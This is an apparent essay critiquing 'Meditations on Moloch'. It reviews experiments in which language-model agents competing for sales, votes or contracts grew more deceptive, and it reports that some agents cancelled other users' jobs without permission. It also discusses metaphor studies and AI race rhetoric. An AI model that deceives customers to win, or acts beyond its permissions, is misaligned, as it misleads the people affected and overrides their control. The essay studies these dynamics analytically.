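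The abstract of "Moloch's Bargain" pairs some performance gains with increases in harm from different training runs. It sets a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, but Llama gained 6.3 points from rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. The 14.0 per cent increase came from text feedback, which gained Llama 5.9 points. In elections, the 4.9 per cent gain is Llama's, but the accompanying increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism are Qwen's. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent and its populism by 8.5 per cent. Only the social media figures all come from one run. The mismatch doesn't reverse any result, but readers can't use the abstract to work out how much harm came with a given gain.

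El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one from before training and one from after. The participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each participant made many of them, so the result is somewhat less certain than it looks.

Lies probably won few of these comparisons. With text feedback, Llama's sales success rose by 5.9 points, but misrepresentation rose by only about 0.3 points. Even if each additional false pitch had been certain to win instead of having an even chance, this would explain less than 0.2 points of the gain. A company could discard the pitches that the checker flagged and keep nearly all the extra sales. Vaguer exaggerations that the checker missed may have mattered more, but the experiment doesn't show that the models had to become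 less honest to win.

The harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again became more popular, but harmful content increased in only 13 of the 20 combinations of model, method and harm, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience.

In terms of Alexander's six steps, El and Zou tested whether competitors who pursue success give up something else of value, and found that they often do. They didn't test whether honest competitors then die out. Liberman writes that evolutionary forces apply to AI agents "in exactly the same way" as to people, but no model in the experiment went bankrupt or left copies. If two sellers both used the trained model, each would presumably win half the comparisons again, so their gains would cancel. El and Zou didn't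 measure whether sellers or buyers would then be worse off than before.

### Pressure and selection

*MemeEconomy* (2026) comes closer to the conditions Alexander describes, comparing AI agents in normal economic conditions with agents close to ruin. Desperation increased misaligned choices in all ten models tested, by an average of 14.8 percentage points, with increases ranging from 6.9 points for Mistral-Small to 26.3 for Qwen3-235B. If AI agents are a fair guide to people, this supports his view that people keep their values more easily when they have resources to spare.

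In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios and then rewrote their own instructions based on the results. When the rules allowed deception, Qwen's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent after one rewrite, and its bids contained more false claims. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means that rare alternatives can't spread in a population that uses it, but a single rewrite can't establish that. More lying didn't always raise the win rate. In dialogues between Kimi and Qwen, the win rate was 66 per cent when the rules allowed deception and 80 per cent when they didn't mention it, although the agents lied less in the second case.

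Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added real selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each run, 20 agents each answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged them 1 unit for each token, or piece of text, they wrote. New agents with reworded copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents never learned the rules or how they had done, so they couldn't plan.

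Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that fined errors, but fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market that charged for text, because agents that wrote less worked less carefully. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, so rewording alone doesn't explain the fall. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for text, the entire final population descended from one founder.

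The pressure was strong. At the start, the average agent wrote 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round, so it would go bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, the average agent wrote 160 tokens and lost only 60 units a round, so it could last until the seventeenth.

Accuracy therefore collapsed because it cost money and nobody paid for it. This is good evidence for the step in Alexander's argument where those who refuse to sacrifice a value disappear. But the market wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent's earnings didn't depend on what the others did, and the average agent lost less money at the end than at the beginning. The careful agents were like rats whose art slows their breeding whatever their neighbours do. The market that fined errors also shows that a change in payment can easily protect a value.

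*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models how users' choice of what to reward affects a lineage of copies of an agent. The copies sometimes have to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and users reward one or the other. The lineage's growth and survival depend on how its copies divide between completing tasks and following the rule. Users who reward good conduct only occasionally may therefore get less of it over time.

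### When cheating doesn't pay

Honest agents can outcompete deceptive ones. In a simulated used-car market in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), one deceptive owner controlled some of the twelve sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. When this owner controlled nine sellers, they earned only 10 to 17 per cent of the revenue, and the three honest sellers earned the rest. Buyers could see ratings, and the deceptive sellers' ratings fell. Deception still damaged the market, as buyers lost money overall and made about six bids a round, compared with ten when only three sellers were deceptive. The sellers couldn't change their strategies, but if they had copied the highest earners, honesty would probably have spread.

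Selection can also favour cooperation directly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) pits strategies written by language models against one another in a Moran process. Strategies that earn more are more likely to be copied, and each copy replaces a member of the population. When populations started with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, cooperation was the most common final outcome for ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two.

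The payoffs for one of the models, Claude 4.6, explain why. Two cooperative strategies playing each other earned nearly 3 points each, but an aggressive strategy earned only 1.89 against a cooperative one and 1 against another aggressive one. The cooperative strategies presumably retaliated, as tit-for-tat does. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents couldn't protect themselves this way because they never dealt with one another.

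Fraud doesn't necessarily leave everyone worse off. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies services such as car repair, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. When agents met only once, sellers often set prices at which customers could expect to lose money, and the market largely broke down. When they met repeatedly, sellers lowered their prices and customers returned. The market then produced far more income than when agents met only once, even though sellers cheated widely. A few sellers also attracted most of the customers, so concentration may have been a bigger problem than fraud.

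### Bad results without a race

AI systems can get bad results as a group even if none of them gains from behaving badly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model and working towards the same goals. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, because treating even 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis, and nobody else in the group of 100, would have cost $1,445 per patient.

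The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams often chose differently from single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 points lower than single agents did, while with the older Sonnet 4.6 the share was only about 1 point lower. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. Neither a model's ability nor its behaviour when working alone reliably predicts how a team of copies will behave.

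Srinivasan and colleagues blame diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, though this estimate may be too high because the model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome. They explained much less of the gap in the news task.

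Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what safety required. These agents had no reward for defecting, unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, who still have that reward after being reminded of their duties.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents with different goals. They ran 77 scenarios in which several users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In one arrangement, a coordinator served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other.

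| Setting and measure | Model | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls: patients scheduled successfully | Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |

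Many of the failures that look like the result of selfishness had other causes. When groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, yet the group usually did better in runs where this happened. In group bookings, the agent that placed the order often hadn't read a request from another user that had already been sent to it.

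The remedies also differed. A team leader improved the use of the computing budget, even when it could only give advice. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success across all scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. For group bookings, letting only a leader check out did little better than rerunning the failed cases. Making the agent read its messages first rescued 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed cases, compared with 46 per cent for a plain rerun. Paliskara and colleagues' results therefore partly support Alexander's idea of a god's-eye view, but an agent with that view doesn't always need power over the others.

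### Could a more careful AI win customers?

If users can tell that an AI harms people around them, they may switch to a more careful one. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models this as a village with two genies. Westly tries to make villagers feel that their wishes have come true, even if that harms their neighbours. Eastly considers possible harms, asks questions and sometimes refuses. Villagers occasionally compare their genie with a neighbour's and tend to switch to the one that seems better.

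Let *s* be the share of villagers who have taken in what their neighbours report about the genies. In one of Lewis-Sandy's settings, with Westly's initial exaggeration counted as 1, Eastly's apparent advantage is

−0.1 + 1 − 0.3(1 − *s*) − (1 − 0.8*s*) = 1.1*s* − 0.4

The −0.1 reflects that Eastly is slightly less useful to the person making the wish. The 1 is the value villagers place on the harm that Eastly prevents. They underrate Eastly by 0.3 until they hear the evidence, which also removes up to 0.8 of Westly's exaggeration. Eastly seems better once *s* is above about 36 per cent.

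Villagers pay more attention to the evidence as more of their neighbours use Eastly. Suppose that *s* = *x*²/(*x*² + 0.25), where *x* is the share of villagers who use Eastly. The tipping point is then about 38 per cent. Below it, villagers tend to drift back to Westly, and above it, Eastly will probably take over.

This hopeful result depends on villagers caring about one another. If they placed no value on preventing harm to others, the careful AI's advantage would be 1.1*s* − 1.4, which is negative even when everyone knows all the facts.

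A large community may also run out of resources before it reaches the tipping point. The first users of Eastly have to spread against the general drift, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of independent voices. Doubling the number of voices roughly squares the resources a community needs, in suitable units.

Eastly's victory could also trap the villagers. If they stress honesty, Eastly might refuse dishonest wishes but grant greedy ones that slowly ruin the village. It can still take over if it is much more useful to each user than Westly. Once everyone uses Eastly, villagers have no other genie to compare it with, and nothing in the model corrects the mistake. Lewis-Sandy concludes that even a harm-minimizing agent that wins the market needs further safeguards.

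### A test of the whole trap

A full test could combine El and Zou's sales pitches with Pilgrim and colleagues' bankruptcies. A hundred AI sellers would offer goods to people with real money to spend. Some sellers would describe their goods accurately, and others would exaggerate. All would pay rent, and copies of profitable sellers would replace those that went bankrupt. The researchers would know each item's true quality, so they could record false claims, profits and the value buyers received.

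| Claim in Alexander's argument | What to run | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Those who refuse the sacrifice disappear | Mostly honest sellers with a few exaggerators, beside a market with random replacement | Honest sellers survive at least as well as under random replacement |
| The advantage vanishes once everyone has made the sacrifice | Markets with only honest sellers and markets with only exaggerators | Sellers still earn more when all exaggerate |
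| Everyone ends up worse off | The same markets, measuring buyers' gains as well | Either sellers or buyers do better when all exaggerate |
| Nobody can restore the value alone | One honest seller among exaggerators | The honest seller prospers and others copy it |
| The sacrifices continue | New temptations, such as refusing refunds, after the first sacrifice has spread | Sellers reject them or stop after one or two |

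Changing the rent would test the role of slack. If Alexander is right, honest sellers should survive longer when rent is low. Sellers descended from the same ancestor aren't independent, so each market would have to count as one result, and the researchers would need to run every version many times.

Another version would let a single agent choose the policy for all the sellers and reward it for their total profit. If that agent stayed honest while separate sellers exaggerated, the sellers would be in a multipolar trap. If it exaggerated too, the sellers would be profiting from fraud, and an agreement among them wouldn't help buyers. Each separate seller should be one agent instead of a team, so that diffusion of responsibility within a team can't cause the exaggeration.

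The researchers could also test a remedy from *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a guarantee that penalises sellers when someone successfully challenges a false claim. In the paper's example, an honest sale of a good product earns 4, while selling a bad product as a good one earns 6. The penalty is 8, and a false claim is successfully challenged with probability *p*. Deception then earns 6 − 8*p* on average, which is less than honesty earns if *p* is above one quarter. If *p* is 10 per cent, deception earns 5.2 and should spread. If *p* is 40 per cent, it earns 2.8, and honest sellers should take over without anyone changing the agents' instructions.

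## What speaking of a god adds and what it hides

One could describe every trap in *Meditations on Moloch* without mentioning a god, and Alexander acknowledges that "nobody literally thinks an ancient Carthaginian demon causes everything". He defends the personification by arguing that imagining someone behind the system "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent". Readers are supposed to imagine someone in charge, work out what that someone would do, and notice that nothing of the kind happens.

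Alexander's best example starts from Bostrom's reply to people who would be content to see superior minds replace humanity. Bostrom says such minds could have almost the whole accessible universe and still leave humans one galaxy. A conqueror might accept that offer, but with competition there is nobody to make the deal with. Alexander points out that rats filling an island don't set aside a corner for artists, and cancer cells don't spare the lungs just because the body needs oxygen.

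But Alexander doesn't keep to his own defence. In the same passage, he writes that these blind processes "fully intend to deny us even one lousy galaxy", and later that the current rulers of the universe "want us dead". Near the end, Moloch offers bargains to everybody. Most readers will take this as a joke or as poetry, but an enemy is easier to remember than the fact that it has no intentions.

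### What the name is good for

In *Research Call Friday 31st Oct*, Rufus, a contributor to the Second Renaissance forum, asks why Moloch caught on with engineers and rationalists who had never studied political economy. He suggests that the name sounds right, that it gives one label to ideas that have several names, such as the tragedy of the commons and collective action problems, and that being a little vague about what it includes helps. He also lists its "agentic aspect" as a reason, but adds that this is a defect too.

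A shared label can help people apply an idea from one field to another. Someone who understands the fish farm example may recognize the same structure in grant applications and ask whether a remedy for one would work for the other. The vagueness that helps the name spread also makes transferring remedies riskier, since a dollar auction and a polluted lake have different ones.

Calling the problem Moloch can also shift blame from villains to incentives, which is useful in practice if the diagnosis is right. On Clearer Thinking, Boeree defined Moloch as misaligned incentives acting on competitive systems with many agents, which doesn't require anyone to be wicked. Alexander makes the same point about sweatshops, and thinks people who reduce Marx to "capitalists are greedy" do him a disservice. If profit margins are thin, replacing a greedy owner with a kind one won't raise wages for long, and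 people who want to help the workers would do better to campaign for a minimum wage.

Speaking of a god also gives people a shared cause. In a LessWrong discussion of mythic writing, one reader bet that Alexander's essay was among the five posts from that community that had done most to lead people to pursue good in the world. Another reader distrusted this kind of success. He wanted "asymmetric weapons", ways of persuading that work only for people who are right, and said that myth isn't one. He has a point, because a good name would have spread almost as well if the theory were wrong. Moloch's popularity is therefore evidence that the name is useful for rallying people, but hardly any evidence about how often competition destroys values.

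### The god of missing technology

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, uses a rival god to make a related objection. His *Meditations on Mot* (2023) is a dialogue between two friends, Carl and Allen. Carl blames almost all suffering on Mot, the Canaanite god of death, who brought famine and drought and now stands for the technology that people lack. Carl holds Mot responsible for diseases that nobody can cure yet, and for the absence of flying cars and miles-high skyscrapers.

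Allen finds this strange. He says no single force holds technology back, because people start without it and have to work hard for each advance. If an agency is stifling research, he thinks it would be clearer to blame overregulation. Carl agrees, and asks why the same objections don't apply to Moloch.

Ngo's argument is about what needs explaining. The Romans had toy steam engines but no industrial revolution. A god of missing technology doesn't help explain why, but Allen's point that early steam engines weren't much use without large coal mines does. Similarly, Carl thinks that discord is the default and that cooperation has to be invented. He considers the limited liability company, which lets people invest in a business without risking everything they own, as important an invention as the steam engine. Strangers found it harder to pool their money before it existed, but we don't need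 a god to explain that.

Carl adds that even a good idea for cooperating needs a lot of dull work. Someone has to build trust, agree on standards, balance interests and repair whatever goes wrong. Someone also has to protect the arrangement from people who would misuse it. Fascism, for example, takes its name from the *fasces*, a bundle of sticks that are stronger together than apart.

Allen replies that coordination at least feels more achievable, since people "could just agree" to act together. Carl calls that phrase "a particularly seductive appeal to magic". He is right about the fish farms, where an agreement would do little without inspectors and fines, but less convincing about the country of electric shocks, where people only need to stop together. Even there, the citizens would need some way to learn that the others were ready, and calling the problem Moloch doesn't give them one.

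A reader of the dialogue objected that coordination matters more than other technologies because it helps determine which technologies people build. That may well be true, but people's failures to coordinate would still have many causes rather than one.

Las Vegas is a good test, because Alexander says he saw Moloch there. Looking down from a tall building, he thought it was glorious that people could build such a city and shameful that they had. He attributes the city to a quirk in the brain's reward circuits, uneven regulation, and people's tendency to gather where others already do. Moloch adds nothing to this explanation. It isn't even clear that the city is a multipolar trap, since many gamblers lose money through their own misjudgement and would do so even if there were only one casino. Ngo's Carl sees the city as a feat of coordination, in which thousands of employees turn up every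 day and do far more than the minimum.

Carl would keep Moloch as a rallying cry and objects only to treating it as a cause, "a reason why the world is one way, rather than another".

### Does selection rescue the god?

Jonah Wilberg answers Ngo in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*. He thinks Ngo's objection works if Moloch is a loose collection of coordination failures. But the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma is a single process with its own law of motion, the replicator equation, which he compares to the law of a pendulum. Wilberg says one could argue that a force causes the decline of cooperators as literally as gravity causes things to fall. He adds that thinkers from the Stoics to Aquinas have seen the laws of nature as evidence of a divine mind. He doesn't endorse that as a logical inference, but he thinks a universal law is a better candidate for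 a god than a collection of separate failures.

The reply clearly works for four of Alexander's fourteen examples: the rats, the sweatshops, the farming peoples and cancer. In each, those with the valued trait leave fewer successors because of it. On a generous reading, the reply also works for four more. The fish farmers may copy richer neighbours, and elections or lost business may remove members of Congress, politicians who offend donors and governments that tax too much. The other six are the two prisoners, the dollar auction, families bidding for houses, arms races, college prestige and scientific statistics. Selection may play some part in a few of these, but Alexander explains them by people choosing in response to one another.

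Even in the four clear cases, the comparison with gravity is misleading. Gravity always pulls a stone down, but the direction of change under the replicator equation depends on the payoffs. Cooperators disappear with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and take over with those of a Harmony game. Whether the process is Moloch's therefore depends on payoffs that come from wages, food supplies or the biology of cells, and an investigator has to find these separately in each case. Allen says that technology is hard to achieve because of entropy, which also follows a universal law, but that doesn't make Mot a good explanation of why nobody has cured a particular disease.

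Without the god, the explanation is narrower but still useful. "The owners who paid more went bankrupt, and the others took their customers" is a real explanation, and someone could check it by counting bankruptcies.

### One enemy, one remedy

Ngo thinks blaming Moloch is better than blaming a few immoral people. But Moloch is still an enemy, and people who have identified an enemy look for a way to kill it. Alexander's way is the Gardener, the one god strong enough to defeat another. Partial remedies look feeble against a god, even when they would be enough for the problem at hand. A fine of more than $299 a month would stop the fish farmers from polluting if inspectors caught every offender. People can avoid a dollar auction by not taking part. Colleges would lose much of their prestige if employers stopped asking where applicants had studied.

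One LessWrong commenter complained that the essay leaves readers unaware that economists already work on these problems. Economists have long studied pollution taxes, bargains among the people affected, and property rights. The commenter had met many readers who, in his view, had gained only an illusion of understanding and so skipped the theory. He also took the fish farms as an argument for private ownership, which overlooks how waste spreads through a lake.

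The charge applies to the essay's last sections but not to all of it. Earlier in the essay, Alexander lists many smaller ways of coordinating, and Wilberg uses the name freely while recommending practical reforms. The name may lead people to look for a single grand solution, but it doesn't prevent them from thinking of others.

### Fate

Alexander writes that Moloch sets business practices and that "no one else has any choice in the matter". This is nearly true for a firm near bankruptcy, but people in most of his other examples have more choice. For instance, he says that a lone scientist has no incentive to adopt stricter statistics. A commenter replied that she can praise colleagues who are stricter than average and criticize those who are laxer. She gives up little by doing this, and it doesn't require everyone to act at once. If enough scientists do it, they will no longer gain from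 careless work.

Fatalistic talk can also help bring about what it predicts. In a stag hunt, persuading the players that competitors never hold back takes away their reason to cooperate. A selfish player in a true prisoner's dilemma would defect anyway, so fatalism does the most damage where people had a chance of escaping.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a similar worry about AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separate the dangers of race rhetoric, which exist even if nobody is seriously racing, from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Talk of a race can crowd out slower discussion about how to develop AI well, and can make people see other countries as threats. It can also encourage a real race, in which developers have a reason to skimp on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend talking about AI as a priority that countries can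 pursue together.

Talk of Moloch differs somewhat from talk of a race. A race has a prize, so a government that hears about one may decide to win it. In Alexander's traps everyone ends up worse off, which gives a government some reason to negotiate instead. But people who use either term tell competitors that the others won't stop, which is the harmful part in a stag hunt. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that such effects are plausible but don't measure their size.

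### Excuses

A sweatshop owner who would go bankrupt if he paid more is in a different position from one who would only earn less, but both can say "Moloch did it". To judge that excuse, we need to know what the owner would have lost by paying more. Similarly, the tailor's freedom to play the violin depends on whether she can live on 44 per cent of the town's trade.

The definition of a multipolar trap also gives a way to check whether someone is caught in one. People in such a trap would prefer that nobody made the sacrifice, so they should welcome a rule that binds all their competitors equally. Suppose a company says that competition forces it to shorten its safety tests, but lobbies against a law that would require longer tests of everyone. It may distrust the regulator or think that foreign rivals would ignore the law. If it can't give such a reason, it probably likes the competition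 more than it admits.

The excuse is even weaker for people who set the terms of the competition. A board that pays managers a bonus for meeting launch dates has created part of the pressure those managers later complain about.

### Do such words change what people think?

Several experiments bear on these charges, although none used the word Moloch. *Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006), a study of stock market commentary, comes closest to Alexander's device. It compared agent metaphors, in which a price acts ("the Nasdaq climbed higher"), with object metaphors, in which something happens to it ("the Nasdaq was pushed higher"). Students at Cornell saw the prices of an index on each of six days, along with a short comment, and predicted the next day's close on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). Daily movements are almost no help in predicting the following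 day's, so the students had no good reason to expect a trend to continue.

The students still expected trends to continue, and more so after agent metaphors. When they saw the prices as a chart, their own forecasts were 1.51 points higher after a rise than after a fall if the comment used an agent metaphor, compared with 0.55 points for an object metaphor and 0.42 for none. When they saw the same prices as a table of numbers, the differences were 1.05 points with an agent metaphor, 0.75 with an object metaphor and 0.93 with none. The metaphor seemed to matter less with the table, but this contrast between chart and table was not statistically reliable for the students' own forecasts. The size of the study is also uncertain, because Morris and colleagues report 64 participants but their statistical tests imply 108.

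This gives some support to the charge of fatalism, because students who read about a market described as acting were more inclined to expect its trend to continue. Much of the effect seems to have come from what they thought the commentator believed. Readers of Alexander could likewise take the god as a sign that he expects the decline to continue, which he does. But a Canaanite god is more obviously a metaphor than a market that "climbs", a phrase so ordinary that few people notice it is one. Morris and colleagues cite research in which people resisted a metaphor's literal meaning once they noticed the metaphor.

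They also studied 1,454 descriptions by real commentators on a CNBC programme in the first half of 2000. Agent metaphors were more common on days when prices rose, and object metaphors on days when they fell. Alexander uses both kinds for a decline, the god and a river running downhill to the sea. The river might convey the same argument with less suggestion of a will behind the decline.

#### Beasts and viruses

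A better-known series of experiments tested whether a metaphor changes the remedies that people favour. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half of them read that crime was a beast and half that it was a virus. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then sorted the remedies people proposed into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools and jobs.

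In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated the study but added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and asked people to rank five policies instead of thinking of their own. The table gives the share of people who favoured enforcement, or who chose to find out more about police and prisons.

| Experiment | People | Beast | Virus |
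|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky: several metaphors in the report | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| One word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Word seen beforehand, outside the report | 236 | 64% | 65% |
| Choosing what to find out more about | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| The same choice, with the metaphor at the end | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues: first choice among five policies, largest experiment | 1,026 | 53% | 55% |

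In the 2011 experiments, one word near the start of the report made a difference of 17 points. The word had no effect when people only had to find a synonym for it before reading, or when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next. In the first experiment, only 15 of the 485 participants named the metaphor as an influence on their answer, and most pointed to the crime figures instead.

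Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments. The first three, with about 250 people each, could have missed a small effect, so they ran the fourth with more than a thousand. In that experiment, 56 per cent of those who read the neutral version put enforcement first, almost the same share as in the other two groups. In the two experiments that asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime moved them towards enforcement, whatever the report called it.

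The follow-up doesn't directly contradict the first two results in the table, because those came from people who had to think of a solution themselves. But in the fourth, people chose from a list of four subjects to investigate, and the difference was just as large. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) also reported an effect when people chose from a list of solutions, but Steen and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) found that opinions on crime had shifted since the early studies and that the metaphors still made a difference. Together, these studies suggest that a metaphor can sometimes influence which remedy people think of, but the evidence is mixed when people choose from a list.

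The charge that giving a problem one name suggests one remedy is plausible but unproven. Calling competition a god might make readers think of slaying it or submitting to it, as calling something a beast suggests hunting or caging it. A writer might weaken any such effect by listing several remedies next to the name, though the results of the crime studies conflict on whether that would be enough.

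#### The name of a game

In the most relevant experiment, reported in *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money. They told some students that it was the "Wall Street Game" and others that it was the "Community Game", but kept the payoffs the same. In the first round, about one third cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the Community Game. Dormitory advisers had picked the students they thought most likely to cooperate or defect, but their choices didn't predict how the students played. An experiment with Israeli trainee pilots had similar results.

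Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues investigated the reason in *Social framing effects* (2012). They too found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". The difference vanished when the players moved one after the other, and when only one of them had a choice. This suggests that the names changed what players expected of their partners but had little effect on their generosity. Many people will cooperate if they think their partner will, so for them a game with the money payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is really a stag hunt.

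The name "Moloch" could work like "Wall Street" and lead competitors to expect the worst of one another. The effect would probably be weaker among AI companies, because they watch their rivals closely and have billions of dollars at stake, while the students knew almost nothing about their partners apart from the name of the game. A name is more likely to influence people who know less about the competitors, such as voters or officials new to the subject.

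Researchers could test these criticisms directly and cheaply. They could describe the same AI race in three ways, with a god, with a river running downhill, and in plain terms of costs and incentives. They could then ask readers how likely the companies are to stop, whether they would sign a pledge if they ran one, how much they blame its chief executive, and which remedies they support. If the criticisms are right, readers of the god version should expect less restraint, blame the executive less and be more inclined to favour a single strong authority.

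### "Moloch made the lab release early"

Suppose someone blames Moloch when an AI company launches a model without finishing its safety tests. To check that claim, one has to restate it as a game in the game-theory sense.

The players are the lab and one rival, each with a model ready. Each can release now or spend three more months on tests. If they release at the same time, each makes a profit of $50 million. If only one releases early, it makes $70 million and the other makes $20 million, because customers rarely switch once they have settled on a product and some go to a third company. A lab that skips the tests also risks losses from faults that testing would have caught. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault that costs the lab $100 million, the expected loss is $10 million. The table gives the lab's expected profit, in millions of dollars, for three values of this expected loss.

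| | Expected loss of 10 | Expected loss of 25 | Expected loss of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The lab releases early, the rival waits | 60 | 45 | 35 |
| Both release early | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| The lab waits, the rival releases early | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **The lab's best move** | Release early | Do what the rival does | Wait |

With an expected loss of $10 million, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma and the remark about Moloch is fair. Both would be better off if both waited, but a lab gains $10 million by releasing early if its rival waits and $20 million if its rival doesn't. They could escape with an enforceable agreement under which releasing early was sure to bring a penalty of more than $20 million, because each lab would then do best to wait whatever its rival did. Competition law might forbid the labs to sign such an agreement, in which case a regulator would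 have to set the rule.

When the expected loss is 25, the game is a stag hunt, and the lab's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. It should wait if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to wait. A false rumour about the rival's launch date could be enough to make the lab release early, and so could a change in expectations as large as the difference in cooperation between the Community Game and the Wall Street Game. A reliable way to see each other's test schedules may be all the labs need for both to wait.

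If the expected loss is 35, a lab does best by waiting whatever its rival does, which makes this a Harmony game, Wilberg's model of the Goddess. If a lab released early anyway, either it made a mistake or someone inside it had other reasons. For example, a manager might collect a bonus for launching this quarter and leave before any fault came to light. "The lab" is itself a kind of personification, because it treats hundreds of people with different interests as one player.

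None of these figures includes harm to the public. Suppose the fault had a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of damage, of which the lab would pay only $100 million. Other people would bear an expected loss of $90 million that the lab's calculation leaves out. A law that made the lab pay $350 million would move the lab from the first column to the last, even if it had no agreement with anyone.

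So a person who blames Moloch for the early release still has to explain:

- who made the decision, and what they stood to gain
- what waiting would have cost the lab
- how likely a serious fault was, and who would have paid for it
- what the lab knew about its rival's plans
- whether anyone had proposed a binding rule, and who opposed it

Short sentences always omit things, and a speaker who knows the answers may use a god's name as a summary. But the name sounds like an explanation even when nobody has looked for the answers.

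### The Goddess in plain terms

One can translate the other allegory, *The Goddess of Everything Else*, in the same way. Its warring tribes begin to trade as soon as the Goddess has spoken. In plainer terms, two neighbouring tribes can trade or raid. Suppose that trade is worth 6 a year to each, that a surprise raid brings in 10 once and ends all dealings between them, and that each year of trade leads to another with probability *w*. Trading is worth 6/(1 − *w*) on average, so it beats raiding if *w* is more than 0.4. For this to work, the tribes need to expect a long enough future together, but nobody needs to want cathedrals or poems.

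The personification makes this condition easy to overlook. The Goddess returns after every disaster with a new plan, and the narrator assures readers that her works "are not ever so easily vanquished". Someone who took this literally might conclude that cooperation will recover by itself. Yet if cooperation had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of the Goddess of Cancer's three counterattacks, it would survive all three only about half the time, and only then would there be people to tell the story.

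The payoffs can also change for the worse. If a new weapon raises the value of a surprise raid from 10 to 30, trade is better only when *w* is above 0.8. Two tribes with a 60 per cent chance of another year's trade would then have good reason to break a peace they previously had good reason to keep.
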